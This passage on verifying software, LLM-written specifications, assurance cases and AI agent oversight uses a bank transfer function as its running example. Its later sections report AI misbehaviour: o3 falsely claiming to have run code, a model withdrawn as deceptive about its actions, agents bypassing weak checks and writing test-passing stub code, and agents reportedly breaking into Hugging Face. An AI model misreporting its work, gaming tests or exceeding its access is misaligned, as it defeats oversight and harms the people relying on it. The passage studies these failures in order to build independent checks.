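Ten researchers complained in a letter to the journal that Fetzer had misrepresented the aims of their field. In Jackson's notation, E, S ⊢ R, both sides could accept that a proof establishes the step from E and S to R, and that whether E is true is an empirical question. They disagreed mainly about how much this matters in practice.

The studies partly support Fetzer, since nearly all the faults lay outside what the proofs covered. But all 26 faults in the table were mistakes in software, or in a description of software or hardware, rather than physical failures, and people can extend proofs to cover many such mistakes. CompCert's developer did so for part of the front end. IronFleet's developers proved that every message fits in a network packet, an assumption that had failed in Verdi. Some things will always lie outside a proof, but how far the proof extends depends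 mostly on how much work it takes to extend it.

Antithesis, a company that sells automated testing, raises a current version of the doubt in *finding bugs in raft implementations*. It grants that formal verification is a great starting point and that building a system like Raft without a formal specification would lead to vastly more bugs. But it argues that the code will be only as solid as the assumptions of whoever writes it, whether a person or a language model, and that formal specifications are rarely complete.

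Antithesis has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its first point applies mainly to designs that are checked in TLA+ and then implemented by hand. Verdi's developers proved the Raft code as well as the design, and Fonseca's team found no protocol bugs in it. The point about incomplete specifications also applies to proved code, as the seven changed lines in IronFleet showed. A bank with a proved `transfer` function would therefore benefit from fuzzing the code around it, especially the parts that read requests, resend them after a failure and convert amounts to 64-bit numbers.

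## Whether the specification says what was meant

In Lahiri's example, a user's request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean either [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. A prover can check a program against either meaning, but deciding which one the user meant is validation, which a prover can't do. If the specification describes the wrong one, the proof succeeds and the user gets the wrong function. Lahiri wrote in 2024 that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches the user's intent, because people express intent informally.

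This user wanted [1, 3, 4], and Lahiri gives a postcondition that settles the question. In words, it is:

```
A: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input
B: every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result
```

Here is how it treats four possible outputs for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]:

| Output | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 4] | Accepts | Accepts |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | Rejects | Accepts |
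| [1, 3] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1, 1, 3, 4] | Accepts | Accepts |

The postcondition rules out the common misreading, but it also accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], because neither condition limits how often a number may appear in the result. Requiring the result to have no repeats would fix this. The gap is easy to miss, even though the specification is two lines long and an expert wrote it to show how specifications remove ambiguity.

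### How well AI systems write specifications

An early test used Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. According to Lahiri, postconditions that language models wrote from ordinary-language descriptions caught one in eight of the bugs, including some that Daikon had missed. Daikon is an older tool that infers properties by watching a program run, so it has no information about what the program was supposed to do. Catching one in eight is a good result for assertions that take almost no effort to write, but a program that passes them could easily still have a bug.

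*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* gave models the code itself. Its benchmark, FormalBench, contains 700 Java programs that the researchers had checked by hand. A model had to add a formal specification to each program, and a verifier tried to prove that the program met it. The best success rate was 16.6%. Programs with loops were hardest, and many of the weaker models could not write valid text in the specification language. When the researchers rewrote a program without changing what it did, for example by renaming a variable, models that had succeeded on the original failed on the new version in 27% to 39% of cases.

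Those models are now old, but a more lasting problem is that an accurate specification derived from code includes the code's bugs. An accurate specification of the original `transfer` would state that moving 30 from an account to itself adds 30 to its balance, and the proof that the code meets this specification would succeed. Such a specification can help a reader notice odd behaviour or help a programmer keep behaviour the same during a rewrite, but it is not evidence of what anyone wanted.

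Newer models do much better at writing annotations that a verifier can prove. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, had three models annotate C programs in a single attempt. Automatic solvers proved about 94% of the resulting conditions for DeepSeek-V3.2, 83% for OLMo 3.1 and 82% for GPT-5.2. However, some of the annotations were trivially true, and even "the balance of a equals the balance of a" would count as a proved condition. The three figures appear to cover different subsets of the programs, each with fewer than half of the 355 available, so they are a poor basis for ranking the models.

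A better test is to run the specification on behaviour that is known to be right or wrong. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, did this with 581 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. An AI agent received a problem in English and wrote a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. The researchers extended Verus so that it could run these as ordinary code, and then checked four things:

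- The precondition accepts valid inputs.
- The precondition rejects invalid inputs.
- The postcondition accepts correct outputs.
- The postcondition rejects wrong outputs.

In the simplest example, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. For [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and the number 20, the answer is 1, counting from 0. A postcondition that requires only that the list contain 20 at the given position would also accept 3. A precondition that requires each element to be larger than the one before would reject this list, although it is a valid input.

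Realistic wrong outputs are hard to invent, but Codeforces has a supply of them. After a competitor's program passes the official tests, other competitors may try to find an input that breaks it, which the site calls a "hack". If the program fails, the researchers have an incorrect output from a real program. On average, each problem had 55 wrong outputs and 21 invalid inputs, along with about 80 correct outputs and about 80 valid inputs that the specification should accept.

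| Model | Passed every test | Passed the tests of correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The gap between the columns represents specifications that accepted all the correct behaviour but also some incorrect behaviour. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this happened on nearly one problem in five. An ordinary test suite contains only correct behaviour, so it would have missed all of these faulty specifications.

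Writing the specification was often harder for GPT-5.3 Codex than writing the program. In 187 problems where the model had written a faulty specification and each input had only one correct output, it wrote a Python program that passed the tests for 153. A company therefore can't infer from an agent's good code that its specifications are good too. The model probably had much more practice with Python than with Verus, so the result doesn't show that specifications are harder in principle.

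Codeforces problems also define the valid inputs and required output unusually precisely, because competitors would complain about any ambiguity. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent translates a clear request into logic. It doesn't test finding out what the user wants, which a vague request such as "remove duplicates" would require first.

### Scoring a specification without an answer key

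Most users don't have a file of known wrong outputs. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that needs only the code and the specification. The Dafny verifier first proves that the code satisfies the specification, as usual. It then tries to prove the reverse, that the specification allows only the output the code produces.

Their example is a function that returns the larger of two numbers, with the postcondition that the result is at least as large as a. For a = 3 and b = 5, the code returns 5, but the postcondition also allows 4. The reverse proof therefore fails, which shows that the specification is too weak. The bank's first specification of `transfer` would fail in the same way, since it allowed a function that did nothing.

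The method has two limits. Some specifications rightly leave a choice open, such as a search that may return the position of any matching element, and these fail the reverse proof. More seriously, the score measures agreement between the code and the specification. If an agent misreads "remove duplicates", writes code that keeps one copy of each number, and writes an exact specification of that code, the pair gets a perfect score. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a step that translates the specification back into English for the user to read.

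Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, solved none of these 2,389 problems, even with four attempts at each. It had solved about 76% of an earlier and simpler set. Each problem required code, a specification and proofs in both directions, and a failure could come from any of these, so the result is mainly evidence that the whole task was too hard for models of that time.

### When one system writes both

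An agent often gets a request in English and produces everything else itself. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested models in this situation on 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. Each model wrote a specification from the request, then a program, and a verifier checked the program against the model's own specification. The researchers also listed each request's requirements by hand and used fixed rules and a solver to check whether the model's specification covered them all. The models never saw this list.

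Averaged over four models, the verifier accepted about 71% of the programs, but only about 44% of the tasks produced an accepted program whose specification covered the whole request. So nearly four in ten accepted programs were proved against a specification that didn't fully match what the user had asked for. Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest of the four, had 73 of its 100 C programs accepted, but only 30 of those had a specification that covered the whole request. The 44% figure may be somewhat too low, because the checking rules gave no credit to specifications they could not interpret.

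A model can write a weak specification without intending to cheat, because a weak specification is easier to satisfy. For example, if an agent wrote `requires n == 0` for `transfer`, Dafny would accept even the version that creates money when the two accounts are the same, since transferring zero never changes the total.

Repairing the program does little for the user if the specification stays the same. When Qian and colleagues let DeepSeek V3.2 revise its C programs in response to the verifier's messages, the number of programs the verifier accepted rose from 34 to 60, but the number that also covered the request rose only from 8 to 11.

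The researchers also tried to improve the specifications by having the model list the individual requirements before formalising them. This raised the share of requirements covered from 72% to 78%. Because the verifier now had more to check, it accepted 66% of programs instead of 71%, but the share of tasks that met both conditions rose from 44% to 46%. A company that ranked agents by the number of verified programs would have concluded that the change made things worse. Given specifications written by the researchers, Sonnet 5 produced between 87 and 98 verified programs out of 100 in each language, so it could do the programming and most of the proving.

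A model can also miss errors when it reviews its own specifications. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge 191 faulty specifications it had written, and it marked 49 (about 26%) as correct. A different model might catch more of these, but it is not fully independent if both models learned from similar text. Lahiri describes keeping one copy of each number as the typical response to "remove duplicates", so a second model would probably accept that interpretation.

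*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an agent that wrote verified security software. Its prover could not detect some defects, which the researchers resolved by testing the software against known answers, checking that it worked with other implementations, and having people review the specifications. All three methods use information that the agent did not produce. When its checks were weak, the agent tried to bypass them and reported success.

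### How well people read specifications

Users may be the only authority on a specification, but two experiments at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory suggest that showing it to them is a poor way to check it when it is a set of formulas. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann gave 62 people, some of them already familiar with formal methods, rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "the robot reaches the flag within ten steps" or "it always stays two squares away from its opponent". Participants had to decide whether a robot that obeyed the rules would stay out of harm and complete its task.

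Participants were right 45% of the time on average, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. They tended to approve the rules, and they did better on rules that worked than on rules that would let the robot fail. Missing a bad specification is the more dangerous mistake. People who knew formal methods were especially likely to be overconfident.

In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley and colleagues tried to improve on this with active learning, in which people work through problems instead of only reading about them. Accuracy was 65%, and active learning made no significant difference, with or without feedback. These experiments used a game, and a payments expert reading about payments might do better. But the game was simple, and a real specification usually has more interacting conditions.

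Experts also make mistakes when they write specifications. Zeng and colleagues cite an analysis that found errors in 10% of the expert-written specifications in DafnySynthesis, a collection that other researchers had used as an answer key. Their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

People seem to do much better with concrete cases. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs from a request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It then shows the user one of these inputs with a proposed output, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined". Suppose the request is to find the elements two lists share. Given [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], some programs return [2, 2] and others return [2]. If the user rejects [2, 2], TiCoder discards the programs that returned it. Asking about [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] wouldn't help, because every reasonable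 program returns [2, 3]. The cases the user approves remain as tests for later versions of the code.

In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-generated code that they judged correctly rose from 40% without TiCoder to 84% with it, and they reported less mental effort. The sample was small, the tasks were short benchmark exercises, and the people who ran the study had built the tool. Still, the difference is large, and the method should help because the user only has to know the right answer in one case, which is usually what a user knows best.

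### Asking the bank

The bank could use the same method before anyone proves anything about `transfer`. Suppose an agent writes three versions of the function. The first is the original, the second rereads the balance of b after changing a, and the third refuses any transfer from an account to itself. They give the same result on most requests. But if a customer with 100 in an account moves 30 from that account to itself, the first version leaves 130, the second leaves 100, and the third refuses. A manager who has never read a postcondition can immediately reject 130 and can decide whether a refusal would annoy customers. The agent then knows whether to add a precondition or specify the case separately.

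The method can only produce questions about differences between the candidates. If the network delivers a request twice, all three versions pay twice, so no question comes up. Similarly, if every candidate keeps one copy of each number, a user who wanted every copy of a repeated number removed won't be asked about it. The bank can reduce this risk by drawing candidates from different models, or by asking for programs based on deliberately different readings of the request. Lahiri also notes that generating enough candidates takes a lot of computation for large programs. It would be sensible to ask about the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, but he lists ranking specifications by the bugs they could prevent as an open problem.

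### Changing the output or the code

An engineer can also look for gaps without asking anybody, using the altered outputs and planted faults described earlier. Altering outputs needs only a few correct examples. Altering the program needs a working implementation but produces faults closer to a programmer's real mistakes. In FormalBench's comparison with human judgement, specifications that people considered complete rejected 91% of the altered programs on average, and those considered incomplete rejected 77%. The two groups' scores overlapped, and a complete specification would reject every faulty program, so a single score should prompt a closer look rather than decide whether a specification is complete.

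The postcondition on duplicates rejects the correct output if a number is dropped or a new one is added. It accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], but only someone who thought of repeating a number would discover this. An empty output is also worth trying every time. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on reducing the guesswork in AI-written software, illustrates property-based testing with a sorting function. The property is that no element of the result is larger than the next one, and a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

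Planted faults measure how tightly a specification fits behaviour that somebody has already accepted as correct. If that person starts from [1, 2, 3, 4], a specification can reject every alteration of it and still describe the wrong function. Asking the user to approve an example output before altering it avoids this and gets more tests from each question.

### Translating the specification back into English

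A third approach is to translate the formal text back into ordinary language so that a person can compare it with the request. According to fernanda's *New open tool*, her colleague Nada built claimcheck for this purpose during a hackathon. A language model turns each proved statement into English without seeing the original requirement. The tool then compares the two texts and flags any disagreement.

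Hiding the request is the important part of the design because it makes the model work only from what the formula contains. A model that had read "no customer can overdraw an account" might read that meaning into a vague formula and describe it in those words. For the bank's first specification, an accurate translation would be "the total of the two balances stays the same and neither is negative". A manager might then ask why it doesn't mention that the money has to arrive.

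Translation can reveal a wrong meaning more easily than a missing condition, especially one that people take for granted when they speak. For example, the postcondition on duplicates might be translated as "the result contains exactly the numbers that appear once in the input". A user who wanted to keep one copy of each number would notice the mistake. But few readers would notice that the formula allows [1, 1, 3, 4], because the English sentence doesn't clearly rule out repeats either.

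A model that compares the translation with the original request may still miss an error, because "remove duplicates" could reasonably match either meaning. GPT-5.3 Codex also failed to notice 26% of its own faulty specifications, which is another reason for a person to read the result. The announcement of claimcheck gives no figures for errors caught or false alarms, so for now the case for it rests on its design. The same announcement promotes a forthcoming product with the promise that Claude "writes code correctly — guaranteed". The proof behind such a guarantee shows only that the code meets its specification, and claimcheck exists because the specification may be wrong.

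Zeng and colleagues used two versions of this check when they built their benchmark. In the first, one model rewrote the request to match the specification, and another judged whether the original and rewritten requests meant the same thing. In the second, they had a Python program written from the specification alone and ran it on existing tests. The second check is more informative where good tests exist, because tests written by someone else can reveal a misreading that two models share.

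### Whether AI will narrow the gap

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers may get a false sense of security when AI automates the specifications. Inc. Russia reports their warning in an article on companies raising money to automate verification. The experiments support them, showing that people tend to approve formal rules they have not fully understood and that an agent's own specification often leaves out part of the request. A successful proof then makes the result look more certain without correcting either problem. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a January 2026 post, makes the related complaint that enthusiasts wrongly assume AI's formal work is free of slop.

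The optimistic case starts from the falling cost of proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal verification mainstream, because the proof checker will reject any nonsense a model invents and make the model try again. He accepts that the difficulty will then move to writing the specification, which still takes expertise and careful thought. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool by Chuyue Sun and colleagues completed a verification project on the Signal messaging app's protocol in half a day for less than 500 dollars, whereas a similar task had previously taken three specialists five months. If specialists no longer have to spend months on proofs, they can spend more of that time on the specification.

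AI can also help with the specification when people have already described the system carefully. Lahiri reports on 3DGen, in which AI agents translated published English standards for network messages into a specialised formal language. The system generated test messages to find mistakes in the translation, and another tool turned the results into correct-by-construction programs that read 20 standard formats. Network standards are a favourable case because engineers write them so that strangers can build compatible software, and because existing programs can check whether a message is valid.

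Many systems have no such description. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that compilers and operating system kernels, the usual examples of successful verification, are among the few, unrepresentative systems whose behaviour is natural to specify. Imperial College London's essay adds that a full formal specification of a messy application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. In these cases, AI has no settled meaning to translate and can only help people decide what they want by showing them the consequences of different choices.

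How much AI helps probably also depends on who uses it. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, Hillel Wayne describes AI as multiplying what TLA+ experts can do, but finds that beginners who use it write poor specifications. About 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude". An expert given a weak specification by an agent will ask what it fails to rule out, while a beginner may stop after seeing a successful check. A bank without such an expert would do better to start by asking its own staff what should happen when an account transfers 30 to itself, and have the agent turn their answer into a postcondition and a test.

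## Written arguments that join claims to evidence

The bank now has a compiled program, a batch of random tests, an exhaustive search and a proof, and each supports a different statement about `transfer`. Its customers want to know whether they can lose money. An *assurance case* is a structured written argument that links a top-level claim, such as that customers cannot lose money, to evidence through sub-claims and assumptions. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a *safety case*. The usual definition, which NCC Group (2024) quotes in slides, limits the claim to "a given application in a given environment", because a system that is dependable in one place may fail in another.

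### Claims, reasons and evidence

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described this type of argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). He thought formal logic was a poor model of how lawyers and scientists reason, since most of their conclusions allow exceptions. In his best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. Harry's birthplace is the *data*. The *warrant* is the general rule that connects the data to the claim, in this case that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. The nationality laws are the *backing* for the warrant. "Presumably" is a *qualifier* that allows for a *rebuttal*, such as the discovery that both of Harry's parents were foreigners.

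Engineers often leave out the warrant, the rule that connects the data to the claim. "All tests pass, so the payments service is reliable" has data and a claim, but omits the rule that "a service that passes these tests is reliable." Once somebody writes that rule down, a reader can ask whether it is true.

Two graphical notations are common. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the British company Adelard, draws claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them as linked shapes. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, a claim is a *goal*, the reasoning that divides it is a *strategy*, a piece of evidence is a *solution*, and *context* records the scope. *Combining software evidence* (2005) illustrates GSN with the goal that a system can tolerate the failure of any single component. Its sample strategy is to eliminate all hazards, and its sample solution is a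 fault tree, a diagram of the events that could lead to one hazard. The content matters more than the notation, and some engineers prefer ordinary prose.

### A case for the transfer service

Here is a case for the bank's claim:

```
CLAIM: Customers lose no money through transfers.
REASON: Money can go missing only through a bad amount, wrong
        arithmetic, overlapping transfers or repeated requests.
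```

  AMOUNTS      Every transfer has an amount above zero.
               Evidence: types. The program compiles, and a person
               has read the module that makes a PositiveAmount.

  ARITHMETIC   A transfer moves exactly n from a to b and touches
               no other account, or it changes nothing.
               Evidence: a proof in Dafny.

OVERLAP      Simultaneous transfers leave the same balances as
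               transfers made one at a time.
               Evidence: a search of every state of the TLA+ model,
               and logs from the real system that match the model.

  REPEATS      The bank pays once if a request arrives twice.
               Evidence: random tests that resend requests.

ASSUMPTION: The database stores both new balances or neither, and
            stored balances survive a crash.
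```

The assumption matters because if the machine stops after storing the new balance of a but before storing the new balance of b, 30 disappears. The Dafny proof ignores crashes, and the TLA+ model changes both balances in a single step, so neither would reveal the loss. The bank could check the assumption by cutting the power to a test machine thousands of times during transfers and adding up the balances after each restart. Otherwise, the only evidence for the assumption is the database vendor's assurance.

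The reason also needs checking. A thief who knows a customer's password can empty the account with a transfer that satisfies all four sub-claims, so the top claim is false. The bank can add a sub-claim about who may request a transfer or restrict the top claim to losses caused by errors in its software.

According to Graydon's 2015 survey, *Formal Assurance Arguments*, most safety arguments conclude that a system's hazards are under control from two premises: somebody has searched adequately for hazards, and every hazard they found is under control. An accident from a hazard that nobody thought of would refute the conclusion. Replacing "searched adequately" with "found every hazard" makes the conclusion follow necessarily, but nobody can establish that premise.

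Each kind of evidence in the case has its own weak points:

| Evidence | Inputs covered | Assumptions needed | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types | Every input, for rules that the types express | Nobody bypasses the types with a cast, and the guarded modules are right | That the right account pays |
| Tests | The inputs that the tests used | The inputs resemble real use, and the expected results are right | That rare or hostile inputs work |
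| Exploration | Every state of a small model | The code follows the model, and the model includes the failures that matter | That the code is right, or that a larger system is safe |
| Proof | Every input that meets the precondition | The checker, compiler and machine behave as the proof assumes | That the property is what users need |

### One doubt reopens the argument

Suppose a reviewer reads this case and remembers integer overflow. She adds an entry to the case:

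```
DOUBT 7:  If b holds almost 2^64, adding n could wrap round to
          a small number.
AFFECTS:  the step from the Dafny proof to the running code
STATUS:   open, so ARITHMETIC and the top claim lack support
```

The proof is still valid, but the doubt is an exception to the warrant that a property proved in Dafny also holds for the running program. The other three sub-claims remain supported for now, so the bank knows which sub-claim needs work.

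An engineer answers the doubt by redoing the proof with 64-bit integers. The new version of the function refuses any transfer that would push b over the limit. The old postcondition required every transfer to succeed if a held enough money, so it has to change too. Because the code has changed, the bank must also recompile it, rerun the tests and compare new logs with the model. Without the written case, someone might have fixed the addition and kept the old proof as evidence, even though it doesn't apply to the new code.

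### The Nimrod Review

Listing doubts helps only if somebody looks for them. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

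Fuel had probably escaped during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air pipe. The design flaws behind this were decades old, and preparing the safety case was the best opportunity to find them. But the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. The flying record was weak evidence about a rare fire, and engineers had added in-flight refuelling long after the aircraft was designed.

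Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter, easy to understand and written in-house. The new name might help a little, since an author who sets out to describe risks has less reason to leave one out.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, who had worked on early safety cases for nuclear software, and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed a more systematic remedy in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They call a doubt like the one about overflow a *defeater*. Whoever writes a case must search for defeaters, record them and explain how each one was resolved. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) presents this search, including the writing of *counter-cases* that argue for the opposite conclusion, as a way to reduce confirmation bias. At the bank, one engineer would write the best possible case that customers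 can lose money through transfers, for which she would need only one convincing example.

Bloomfield and Rushby also restrict the form of the argument. Authors build it from five kinds of step, each of which needs a *side claim* to justify it:

- *Concretion* replaces a vague claim with a precise one, as when "lose no money" becomes a postcondition. The side claim is that the precise version captures what customers care about.
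- *Decomposition* divides a claim into parts, such as the bank's four sub-claims. The side claim is that the parts cover the whole, which the thief with the password disproved.
- *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as the code with its TLA+ model. The side claim is that the code follows the model.
- *Calculation* derives one value from others, such as a failure rate from a number of tests. The side claim is that the formula applies.
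- *Evidence incorporation* connects a sub-claim directly to a test report or a proof. The side claim is that the evidence is relevant and strong enough.

Requiring an author to fill in a side claim resembles using data types that can't express an invalid state. The author can't silently skip the claim, but can still fill it in badly.

Some doubts will remain, such as the chance that a stray particle flips a bit in memory. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes these as the *residual* part of the method, which somebody must accept before the case is complete. The same study describes a simple score from earlier research that also uses defeaters. A case that has resolved six of its seven defeaters scores 6|7. The score is easy to misread. If a reviewer finds an eighth defeater, it falls to 6|8, although the service is no worse and the bank knows more about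 it. An author could also raise the score to 16|17 by adding ten trivial doubts and resolving them all.

Assurance 2.0 can also express confidence as a probability. Suppose the bank is 99% sure of each of its four sub-claims and of the assumption about the database, and that these are independent. The probability that all five are true is 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 95%, but each 99% is somebody's judgement. Graydon and his colleague Holloway examined such calculations in separate work and reached rather negative conclusions. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to escape this criticism, but they concede that the absolute values mean little and that the numbers are useful only for comparison. For example, the bank could use them to decide whether to spend another month on the proof or on testing the database.

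Requiring people to search for defeaters cannot make them doubt what they are sure of. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case could have recorded 50 easy doubts and still missed the hot pipe. The method would work better if the person looking for defeaters did not have to defend the project and had time to examine the aircraft as well as the documents.

### Formal arguments and their critics

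Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed making assurance arguments wholly or partly formal, which might let a machine check them as it can check a proof. None gave substantial evidence that this brings a benefit, or even that it addresses a problem engineers really have.

Graydon's main objection is that a machine can find *formal fallacies* but not fallacies that depend on meaning. A formal fallacy is visible in the shape of an argument, whatever its words mean, as when the conclusion is also one of the premises. His example of the other kind uses a fictional company called Desert Bank. Given that banks are next to rivers and that Desert Bank is a bank, a machine derives that Desert Bank is next to a river. A person sees at once that "bank" has two meanings.

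Greenwell and colleagues had earlier examined three real safety arguments and found 45 fallacies. Sixteen used reasons that were not appropriate to the claim, and ten involved ambiguous language. Two claimed that a whole system has a property because each of its parts does, like the bank's daily limit that held separately for the app and the branch. None of the kinds of fallacy they found was strictly formal, and formalisation would not necessarily have exposed any of them. For example, a checker would accept the rule "if people have reviewed the code and the unit tests pass, the program meets its deadlines", although neither condition concerns timing.

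Formal arguments also have a drawback. Managers and mechanical engineers need the argument when they change how they operate the system, but they may be unable to read it. Graydon therefore suggested experiments, such as timing reviewers with and without a tool that finds formal fallacies for them.

Rushby had argued before the survey that letting machines check the logic would leave expert reviewers more time for the questions that need them. He also pointed out that human review is unreliable, since each of the two reviewers of those three arguments had missed flaws that the other found. Graydon replied that nobody had measured whether people miss formal fallacies, which was the relevant question. He credited Rushby with being the only surveyed author to say openly that the benefit was a hypothesis that needed testing.

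Later researchers have conceded some of Graydon's points. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) favour checking assurance cases by machine but accept that the cases are mainly for human readers. Assurance 2.0 keeps the explanation in ordinary language. These changes address the burden on readers, but they don't supply the missing measurements. In the meantime, a tool could usefully do the clerical work at the bank, though people would still have to judge the reasons. The tool could check that every sub-claim has evidence, that the evidence belongs to the current version of the code, and that no doubts remain open.

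### What an agent reports and what it ran

The agent that wrote `transfer` might also supply all the evidence in the bank's case. Its final message to a manager, such as "Dafny verified the function, TLC found no violations and all tests pass", is then itself a claim that needs evidence.

Such messages can be false. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model without giving it any tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway. When a user asked for a random prime number, it described generating one with a program and testing it. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, the model blamed a copying error. Transluce knew these reports were false because the model could not run any code. However, Transluce was looking for such cases, so its results are poor evidence of how often they occur in ordinary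 work.

The problem has continued in newer models. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and not always honest about which actions it had taken.

An honest report can also weaken a review, because a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation along with its code tends to accept the agent's account of what the code is for. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) attributes this point to researchers at Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, who applied three safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a typical AI developer, reconstructed from public documents. The researchers also describe how an agent's code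 and tests gradually become the standard for judging its later work, so any consistent blind spot ends up in the tests as well. The study identifies ways oversight could fail but doesn't measure how often they happen.

The bank can avoid relying on the agent's message by having a separate machine run the checks. The agent submits its code but has no password for this machine. The machine then follows fixed steps:

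1. It computes a digital fingerprint of the submitted code.
2. It fetches the specification, tests and generators from files that the agent can't edit.
3. It runs the compiler, Dafny, TLC and the tests.
4. It writes the fingerprint, the commands and their full output to storage that permits adding records but not changing them.

The assurance case then cites these records, and the fingerprint connects each result to one version of the code. A reviewer could read the records before the agent's explanation. The records show what ran and what the results were, but a record of 10,000 successful tests can't show that the tests included a transfer from an account to itself.

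The bank's build should block merges until the separate machine has recorded a success, because a later review may come too late. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the review arrives around 30 minutes later, when engineers may already have merged the code. Somebody also needs the authority to withdraw the code if a new doubt appears. In the AI companies' public documents, the researchers found a named role that can approve a temporary deployment before an audit finishes, but none that can withdraw it.

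### StrongDM's unread code

StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling who can access computer systems, has gone further than most in removing people from software development. In February 2026, its team of three engineers published two rules that bar people from writing or reviewing code. The engineers design specifications, curate test scenarios and watch the scores, while AI agents do the rest.

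Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* explains how StrongDM responded when its coding agents at first wrote code that returned "true" regardless of its input, which passed the tests but did nothing useful. The company described in detail how customers would use the software, hid these scenarios from the agents, and had an AI system judge how often a customer would get what they needed. It also built working copies of services its product connects to, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real services.

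As an assurance case, the top claim would be that the software does what customers need, and the evidence would be the share of successful scenarios. The hidden scenarios are a real strength, because an agent can't write code to fit a test it hasn't seen. The weak points are in the assumptions:

- The copies must behave like the real services. In Dubray's restaurant software, an emulator included a field that the real payment processor never sent, so a recovery procedure worked in every test and could never have started in real use.
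- The judge must recognise failures. Stanford Law School warns that AI systems on both sides may share blind spots. If an agent makes a mistake in 10% of its tasks and an independent judge misses a tenth of the mistakes, 1% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. If the judge misses half of them because it makes the same mistakes, the figure is 5%.
- Customers must be the right people to imitate. An access-control product also has to keep out attackers, who won't follow a customer's steps and need only one way in.

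Stanford Law School's essay gives no count of defects in StrongDM's product, so we can't tell from it whether the code is worse than code that people have read. It may well be better, as the essay acknowledges. Human review is only one way to get an independent check. For `transfer`, most of the judging needs no AI, because a compiler, a proof checker or a sum of balances gives a definite answer. AI judges are riskier in a case like StrongDM's, where success means satisfying a customer and no exact answer exists. People could at least read a random sample of the scenarios that the judge approved and count how many it got wrong.

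Someone also has to be accountable for the result. Stanford Law School observes that a vendor could truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the software, other agents tested it and the scores were high enough, but the customer would have no standard for deciding whether to accept this. An assurance case would let the customer question details such as who chose the scenarios and how closely the copies match the real services.

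### Safety cases for training runs

AI developers have begun to apply the same idea to their models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers could argue that a current model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. For a more dangerous model, they could argue that their safeguards work or that the model would not use its abilities to cause harm. The paper described the methods for such cases as still at an early stage.

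*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants this argument to start earlier, because some of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and waiting until release was evidently too late. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring "structured safety documentation" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for its results.) Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet be as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

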